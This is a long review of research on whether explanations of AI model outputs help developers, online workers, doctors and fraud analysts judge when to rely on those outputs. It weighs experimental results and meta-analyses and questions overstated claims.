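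Developers who use explanations find them hard to interpret. Those interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) used them mainly to judge whether a vision model would work on unfamiliar cases. When a heatmap highlighted an irrelevant object, they struggled to tell whether this was noise or a sign of a real weakness. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), 14 practitioners at Microsoft tried a tool that groups a vision model's errors by visual features. They said it gave them ideas for fixing the errors, but four could not describe the features in one of the groups, sometimes because a feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

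A newer kind of tool lets developers test a suspicion immediately. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight researchers and engineers two faults to investigate in versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The tool listed labelled components found by a sparse autoencoder and scored how much each contributed to an answer. Participants first saw only the scores. They could then change a component's activity a with a slider:

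a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles it. Seven of the eight participants recognised that text on a picture was misleading the model. All eight recognised a gender bias, in which replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Six said they trusted what they learned mainly because they had seen the model respond, rather than because the explanation sounded plausible.

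All eight participants also corrected the wrong answers, including some who had not worked out the fault or which component caused it. This is a little worrying because someone who keeps switching components off until the right answer appears has fixed the model's answer for one picture but may have damaged its answers for others, a risk the participants raised themselves. The researchers had also chosen the pictures and displayed the correct answers, so participants did not have to find the failures. Everyone used the scores before the sliders, so some of the progress may have come from practice, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge.

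Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics project in which Agia and colleagues estimated each training example's influence to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. Agia's team achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data.

### Subgroup tests and data from a second site

Developers can also look for faults without using explanations. *Deep Learning Automation Risk* (2024) describes slice-based evaluation, in which developers divide the test data into subgroups and measure performance on each. Comparing the older classifier's performance on horse pictures with and without the tag would almost certainly have made its fault obvious. But nobody would have made that comparison without already suspecting the tag, so subgroup testing has much the same weakness as TCAV. Its advantage is that it measures how much a fault matters. For example, it can show that a model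 misses twice as many tumours in women as in men, which a heatmap can't.

Tools can make this kind of testing easier for people who don't build models. In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) found that designers were better at judging how a vision model performed in particular contexts when they used a tool for exploring its failures than when they used interactive model cards, which summarise a model's properties.

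The great strength of testing on data from a second site is that developers don't need to suspect a particular fault first. A developer who had never thought about letters or arrows would have seen the drop in performance on Spanish X-rays. But they would not have learned from it what to fix, and the aeroplane classifier could have passed such a test. Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations detect failures without explaining their origins. This is true of an accuracy score, but swapping the letters on two X-rays also tests the model's outputs, and it did identify a cause. The swap required a good guess about which part of the picture to change, and the saliency maps helped with that guess.

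Developers can also check the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a model can tell a dataset's COVID-19 patients from the others, other models could use the same property as a shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method finds only the properties that someone chose to check, and a model trained on the data might not use them. But it can keep developers from training a faulty model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that collecting more data does not necessarily prevent a model from learning shortcuts.

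## Deciding case by case whether to follow a model

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can paste the tag onto other pictures and check whether the model's output changes. A loan officer with one application and five minutes usually can't run such a test but still has to decide whether to follow the model's output. Following a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. An explanation can reduce one of these errors and increase the other, so researchers need to measure both.

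They also ask whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that a rational developer would combine the two only if the combination adds something. There can be other reasons to keep a person involved, such as a legal requirement. But if the model would do better alone, involving a person leads to more wrong decisions.

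### How agreement alone can raise accuracy

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 of 100 cases. These invented figures show what might happen when its users start to see explanations:

| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| Prediction and explanation | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |

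Accuracy rises by 4 points, and a researcher could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions. But users became worse at catching errors, and now follow 80% of the wrong outputs instead of 60%. Their accuracy rose only because they agreed more often with a model that is usually right. If they followed correct and wrong outputs at the same rates with a model that was right half the time, explanations would lower their accuracy from 60% to 55%.

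For questions with two possible answers, the general rule is

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right outputs that people follow and w is the share of its wrong outputs that they follow. An explanation that raises r and w by the same amount d changes accuracy by d × (2p − 1). That is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though the explanation has given people no help in telling right outputs from wrong ones.

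Complementary performance is harder to achieve. To beat the model, people have to correct a larger number of wrong outputs than the number of right outputs they reject. With the model in the table, someone who rejects 10% of the right outputs loses 8 cases, and must correct at least 9 of the 20 wrong outputs to beat the model.

### Experiments that compare explanations with predictions alone

Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in seven earlier experiments that had figures for people alone, the model alone and the two together. Explanations had helped people in these experiments, but the model alone always did better than the combination. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the model scored 87.0%. When a model is that much better, people probably make most of its mistakes and many others, so they can correct few of them.

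The researchers therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people, and chose the questions so that the model was about as accurate as an average person. In two of the tasks, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, people judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some people saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted influential words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

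People working with the model did better than either alone on every task. But adding explanations did not significantly increase accuracy over showing people just the model's answer and confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, as the formula implies for a model of moderate accuracy.

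A pilot with beer reviews suggests how this happens. If the explanation highlights a favourable first sentence, a reader can easily stop there and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting both favourable and unfavourable words made people somewhat less likely to follow the model's wrong answers, but they were less accurate overall than with one-sided highlights. Bansal and colleagues then showed both sides only when the model was unsure, which produced no significant improvement either.

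This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers gave people plenty of opportunity to correct the model and compared explanations with a confidence figure, which is very easy to display. However, the participants were online workers, and people may have little to learn from an explanation when the task needs no special knowledge.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues report a January 2020 experiment with 300 online workers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half the workers used census records to judge whether someone had a high income, and half used COMPAS data to judge whether a defendant would reoffend. For each task, one group of 50 had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a short rule that nearly guaranteed it for similar cases. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was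 right.

On the income task, people shown a model's prediction did better than people without help, and explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither predictions nor explanations made a significant difference. Explanations did not change how often people followed the model. Only 14 of the 200 people who had a model's help were more accurate than the model, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

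Alufaisan and colleagues say that low statistical power does not explain the result, but they planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects. If scores in each group varied as much as they did among people judging defendants without help, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 3.6 percentage points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

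A good explanation should also help people notice when a model's reasons are bad. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this by asking 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Everyone who got help saw the same good model's predictions, but the saliency maps varied. Some maps came from that model and mostly highlighted the face. Others came from a model trained to rely on the background, and a third set highlighted random places near the edge of the picture.

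| | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| People with predictions | 8.4 |
| With predictions and accurate maps | 8.0 |
| With predictions and background-model maps | 8.5 |
| With predictions and random maps | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding a map of any type made no significant difference. People's answers were also about as close to the model's guesses when the maps were faulty. They rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the accurate maps. One participant wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct".

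That participant was right, because the predictions were good whatever the map showed, so ignoring a bad map did no harm in this experiment. It could do harm if the map correctly revealed a fault that affected only a few cases. Chu and colleagues' experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so the maps could still have had smaller effects. A simpler change, naming the model Pat and giving it a picture, led to the same average error as the accurate maps, 8.0 years.

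### Whether people read explanations, and how to make them think

Explanations may change so little partly because people barely look at them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside the explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that case missed the instruction.

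Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which gave people little reason to read on. But participants also spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% at the first choice to 72.3% at the final one, close to the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI. They took 46% less time over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have treated the explanation as something to consult when they and the AI disagreed, which saves effort but leaves the mistakes they share with the AI unchecked.

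Designers can try to make people think before they see advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which means arranging the task so that people have to reason for themselves. They compared three designs with ordinary explanations:

- people decide first, then see the AI's answer and may change their own;
- people see the AI's answer only if they ask for it;
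- people have to wait before the AI's answer appears.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Miller (2023) notes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the reduction was slight and that overall performance did not differ significantly. If people reject more of the model's wrong answers but their accuracy hardly changes, they are either catching very few extra errors or also rejecting more right answers.

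Participants also liked these designs least, so a company that surveys its users might remove the feature that protects them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), who probably need the least protection. If a hospital or bank adds a waiting period for everyone, careful staff may use the time to think while others do not.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

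Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, proposed a general reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations help people decide whether to rely on a model's answer only to the extent that they let people verify it, and that describing the model's reasoning is not enough. They also argue that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify with any explanation, so no explanation technique will help much.

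A maze is the clearest case where an explanation helps people decide whether to follow a model. Finding the way out of a large maze can take minutes, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A saliency map that highlights someone's eyes does not let people check the model's estimate of that person's age. A rule that links earlier offences to reoffending does not let them check a prediction either, because the outcome lies in the future and many people who match the rule never offend again.

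*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports experiments that used mazes and a simulated AI. The experiments are based on the idea that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of checking the AI's answer against those of accepting it. A person may not need an explanation when the task is easy, and reading one saves no effort if it is as hard to follow as the task is to do.

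Across five studies with 731 people, over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance under some of these conditions. The fifth study estimated how much people valued different explanations by adapting a psychology method that measures how much reward someone will give up to avoid mental effort.

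These results support Fok and Weld and add a condition. People must be able to check the answer, and checking must also be easy enough, or the stakes high enough, for them to bother. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people could have checked the AI's lists of ingredients against the photographs, at least in part, but many apparently did not, since they caught fewer errors when shown the lists than when shown pictures of similar plates.

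The hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed fits less well. Highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake, but they made people more accurate, although much of the benefit came from closer reading. An explanation can apparently help people who can't verify the answer.

Fok and Weld's argument could also become circular, because after any experiment someone can easily say that a successful explanation must have made the answer verifiable. A fair test would measure verifiability first. Researchers could show one group answers with explanations, pay them to check the answers, and record how quickly and accurately they tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers could then predict which explanations would reduce over-reliance among other people doing the ordinary task.

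If verification is what matters, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual process matters much less for deciding whether to rely on an answer than for deciding whether to deploy the model. A route drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, even if the AI found it by an entirely different process. The route is far less useful to a reviewer deciding whether to release the maze-solver, because it confirms one answer without showing how the model will do on other mazes.

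### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks recommendations are part of the problem. A person who sees an answer first tends to fixate on it and look for reasons to accept it. He compares two friends, one who always tells you what to do and then justifies it, and another who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. He wants decision aids to work like the second friend, and calls this approach "evaluative AI".

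For example, a doctor could pick influenza from a list of possible diagnoses and see which of the patient's symptoms count for and against it, then do the same for pneumonia. The tool would not need to recommend a diagnosis. Miller recommends this approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options, but not for people who make hundreds of quick decisions a day.

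Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. To measure the evidence, the researchers used

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

where x is a feature of the house and h is one of the price classes. Suppose 60% of expensive houses are well built and 15% of other houses are. Good construction then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against that price, and a weight of zero means the feature is irrelevant.

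The first group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer. Each person judged 12 houses, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was wrong about six.

| | Matched the model when it was wrong | Differed from the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
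| Answer and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Same evidence, answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the answer reduced over-reliance by about 20 points whether or not people saw evidence about the other prices, but the extra evidence prevented most of the rise in under-reliance. People who saw evidence on all three prices also scored best on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones, and they took no longer than the others.

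The result depends heavily on the model's high error rate. With evidence on all three prices, people avoided about 21 more of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw a plain recommendation, but rejected about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, then out of 100 houses they would avoid about two more wrong answers and reject about six more right ones. A plain recommendation would then lead to more accurate decisions, and would be the better choice unless accepting a wrong answer did several times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People might behave differently with a better model, so a designer should test the approach at the accuracy the real model will have.

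When a model's evidence is wrong, it can also mislead people who consider every option. For one house in the high price class, nearly all the evidence the model showed favoured a medium price. In a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw evidence on every price class chose medium.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations that sound like a colleague's, so people may understand them more easily than a chart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge incomes from census records or to predict whether students would pass a course. All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

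Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks, so a small, equal rise in agreement would barely change accuracy, and the experiment would probably not detect the change.

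The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. About 30% of people who saw only predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw either persuasive style. These differences were not statistically significant.

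GPT-4o was already dated when the experiment was published. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same instructions, compared the texts, and do not expect the results to change much. But text in a similar style could still have a different effect if the newer model were right far more often or gave reasons that people could check. Explanations about income and exam results offer little to check, since a fluent account of why a student might fail does not show that the student will.

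In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims each. With each claim, they showed a language model's verdict, how certain the model was, and two documents it had used, which people could click to open. One group saw no further explanation, another read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to ask for more research.

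Participants most often named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the model was right and whatever explanation they saw. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed incomplete or wrong. The more participants trusted the model, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents.

These findings fit the verification argument, because a document can show whether a claim is true, which a model's account of itself cannot do. But people's opinions about what helped them are weak evidence that it did, as earlier experiments with preferred explanations showed. People may also rely on a good summary instead of checking the documents. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on any of a language model's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Placing the documents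 on the same screen makes checking easier, which on Vasconcelos's account should make people more likely to do it.

The setting was also artificial. In pilot sessions, people read the documents and mostly ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and stopped asking whether the claim was true, asking instead whether to use the AI's verdict. People who have time to read all the evidence may not need the model's explanation, or even its verdict.

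### What the meta-analyses add

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of whether explanations improve decisions made with AI. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so its estimates are more precise than those from small groups of participants. Marusich and colleagues cite it as showing that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve people's performance more than predictions alone. This agrees with the experiments by Bansal, Alufaisan and Chu.

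Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues have studied the broader question of whether people and AI do better together. Their 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Both meta-analyses give differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

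| | Combination against people alone | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 | +0.53 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But the person and the AI together still did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The two analyses agree even though they share almost no studies.

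The negative figure for 2026 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. It may also be slightly too negative. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, so always comparing the combination with the higher score makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Without the outlying experiments, the figure shrinks to −0.20 but is still clearly negative.

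Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI gained more over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This need not contradict the experiments that compared explanations with predictions alone, because it compares different experiments with each other, and those that included explanations may also have had better AI, different tasks or more motivated participants. The researchers analysed each such factor separately and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They call the findings exploratory and say they do not establish causes.

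It also matters which outcome is measured. People can do better than they would alone just by agreeing more often with a strong AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that such gains were much larger when the AI was better than the person. They report no matching association between explanations and outperforming the better of the two, though they do report that outperforming it was associated with having the person and the AI handle different parts of the work (p = 0.031), with the same caveats.

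Their result also covers only generative AI, because they excluded experiments with simple predictive models and simulated AI. It therefore isn't direct evidence about feature scores on a credit model or routes drawn by the simulated AI in the maze studies. A chatbot's explanation may be part of the help itself, as when a person asks for a draft and gets the reasons for each change. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and describe those checks as small.

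Another of their exploratory findings is that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). Nearly all the experiments on explanations described above recruited people online. These people had little training in the task and lost at most a small bonus by being wrong, so the results may not carry over to radiologists or fraud analysts.

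## What happens when professionals use explanations

Professionals might use explanations better than online workers do, because they know the subject and often have information the model lacks. But they might also read the explanations less carefully, because they have many cases to review and trust their own judgement. Researchers have tested explanations on doctors and fraud analysts, and have studied how child-welfare workers use a model's scores in real decisions.

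### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the strongest of the medical experiments in *JAMA* in 2023. It was large and randomised, and it included models that were wrong in a known way. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients who had respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Without help from a model, they were right about 73% of the time.

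According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's ratings of how likely each condition was. In those six, 226 clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model, and the other 231 saw only the ratings.

Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to see that this model was looking in the wrong place and to ignore it. Accuracy changed from the 73% baseline by this many percentage points:

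| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw a biased model were much less accurate than they had been with no model, even when they also saw heatmaps. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this. The heatmaps may have recovered about a fifth of the overall loss, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

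These heatmaps correctly revealed the fault that made the predictions wrong, but many clinicians still followed the predictions. In Chu and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, by contrast, the maps were faulty and the predictions were good. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who doesn't know that a model can estimate age from bones may take a highlighted collarbone for noise.

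The same figures give a rough idea of how common a bias must be before a model does more harm than good. If q is the share of patients for whom the model is biased, the gains and losses cancel out when

(1 − q) × gain = q × loss

With ratings only, the gain is 2.9 and the loss 11.3, so q is about 20%. With heatmaps, it is about 33%. These thresholds are uncertain, and real patients may differ from the ones in the survey. But whoever deploys the model needs to know q, and they can find it by testing the model separately on patients over 80, not by looking at a heatmap of one patient's X-ray. Jabbour recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour through careful validation before deployment.

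The clinicians were younger than average for their professions. They answered a web survey, so they could not examine the patient or order another test, as they could have on a ward. They also saw only six cases with AI, which gave them little chance to learn from experience that a model overdiagnosed pneumonia in old people.

### More favourable results in medicine

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays and analysed the results for six. They compared advice that came with an annotation on the X-ray, marking where the condition could be seen, with the same kind of advice without one. They also told physicians that the advice came either from an AI or from an experienced radiologist.

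Annotations improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The two improvements are close, so the experiment is weak evidence for Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that non-specialists benefit more, though the conclusion is plausible because radiologists have less to learn from being shown where to look. On the hardest X-ray, the annotation seemed to help radiologists a lot too.

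All the advice was correct, so an annotation that made physicians more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, could have produced the same gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a favourable result from a survey that used only correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

Annotations may do better than Jabbour's heatmaps even when the advice is wrong, because a physician can look at the marked spot and check whether the lung is cloudy there, the kind of verification Fok and Weld consider necessary. The heatmaps only showed which areas had influenced the model. Gaube's experiment does not show whether physicians would check the marked spot or simply accept it.

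Changes in confidence did not match changes in accuracy. Annotations changed physicians' confidence by no more than about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Radiologists became 0.32 points more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

Research on melanoma has moved from measuring confidence to measuring accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used a system that names the features dermatologists look for in a mole and shows where they are. The 116 clinicians reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system than with an AI that gave no explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* cites this result to support using explainable AI in patient care.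 Greater trust is a poor reason to use it unless that trust matches how reliable the system is.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, measured accuracy directly. In the study, 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with only an AI's diagnosis and later with a diagnosis and explanations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This gain is equivalent to slightly less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

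The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, and explanations always came second, so some might have noticed more on the second look even without an explanation. The average also combines cases where the system's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's errors. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated more often when they disagreed with the system or found a mole difficult. At least some of them seem to have been weighing the advice, although the eye-tracking doesn't show that their judgement improved.

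The explainable system was also nearly as accurate as an ordinary neural network on this task, which is relevant to a hospital choosing a system. On images from outside sources, its balanced accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary network. The researchers added explanations by training the system on ones that dermatologists had written.

Good evidence is scarce in the wider medical literature. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The final increase, one more correct reading in every 125, was not statistically significant.

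Several medical studies did not test how doctors performed with a model's predictions but no explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung-cancer treatment would control the disease, first alone and then with a model and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the model's predictions alone might have produced that gain. With the model and scores, the physicians also predicted control more often, correctly identifying more of the patients whose disease was controlled and slightly fewer of those whose disease was not. A 2018 study by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, often cited in support of SHAP, likewise compared anaesthesiologists who had a model and explanations with those who had neither.

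### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

The two best-known experiments in finance used the same retailer, the same model and the same three professional fraud analysts. The model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts mostly review the ones in between. These are the orders the model is least sure about, where good human judgement can add the most.

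The first experiment, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used 1,300 past orders whose outcomes were known. The analysts first reviewed orders using only the purchase details, then others with the model's score as well, and finally others with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six influential features, in red if they suggested fraud and green if they didn't. The researchers compared explanations from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another technique for scoring features.

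| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, so analysts who saw only the details and the score were about as accurate as a coin toss. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but these gains were not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues still list among their main conclusions that explanations appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy. The researchers had planned the last stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

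Later accounts have overstated the finding. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, say the earlier team reported a statistically significant gain from explanations. The 2021 results showed a clear benefit only in speed, and only compared with analysts who had no score.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

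Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment because they thought the first one differed too much from the analysts' real work. They made these changes:

| Condition | First experiment | Repeat | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent orders | 50% | 15%, as in the real review queue | Analysts who expect fraud to be uncommon will miss a lot of it when half the orders are fraudulent |
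| Measure of success | Mainly accuracy | Revenue lost through errors | Errors differ in cost, and so do orders |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst | Forcing a decision turns doubt into guesses |
| Misleading explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features | Any list of features might change how carefully people work |
| Orders per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Larger samples give more precise results |
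| Questions about confidence | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | Researchers can compare confidence with and without explanations |

The researchers also interviewed the analysts afterwards. The irrelevant explanations listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

The new measure of success is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

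loss = Σ [ wrongly declined × (β + δλ) + wrongly approved × α ] × v / Σ [ legitimate × (1 + λ) × v ]

Here v is the value of an order, λ is the customer's expected later spending as a multiple of v, β is the chance of losing the sale after a wrongful refusal, δ is the chance of losing the customer, and α is the penalty for approving a fraud. The researchers used the data and conversations with the analysts to set λ at 3, β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and α at 3. With these values, declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. They counted each escalated order as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes.

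This measure can rank decisions very differently from accuracy. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. If all orders had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. Every group in the repeat was less than 85% accurate but lost less money than that analyst would.

| | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
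| Order details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds |

The score made analysts about 28 seconds faster per order without costing the retailer money. Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. At ten minutes per escalation, this drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

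None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or reduced lost revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts down by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and showing analysts random or irrelevant features led to similar decisions. In a longer version of the study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) suggest that the explanations gave analysts more to look at but no new information.

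The explanations made analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Showing them random or irrelevant features did not increase their confidence, and they rated that information as much worse. Analysts could therefore recognise a bad explanation, but good explanations did not improve their decisions.

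Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful, but their experiment was too small to show that they were useless. Each condition included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a difference of 11 points with a margin of error of about 16 points. Explanations could have made analysts moderately worse at catching fraud, or slightly better, without the experiment detecting it.

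The order of the conditions is another weakness. Analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the display. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. But the study included every analyst who does this job for the retailer, and the slowdown remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the three.

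The researchers also present the repeat as a drastic reversal of the first experiment and attribute the difference to its more realistic design. The score did lower accuracy in the first experiment and raise it in the second. But neither team found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score, so the results differ less on that comparison than the researchers claim. The repeat also changed several conditions at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

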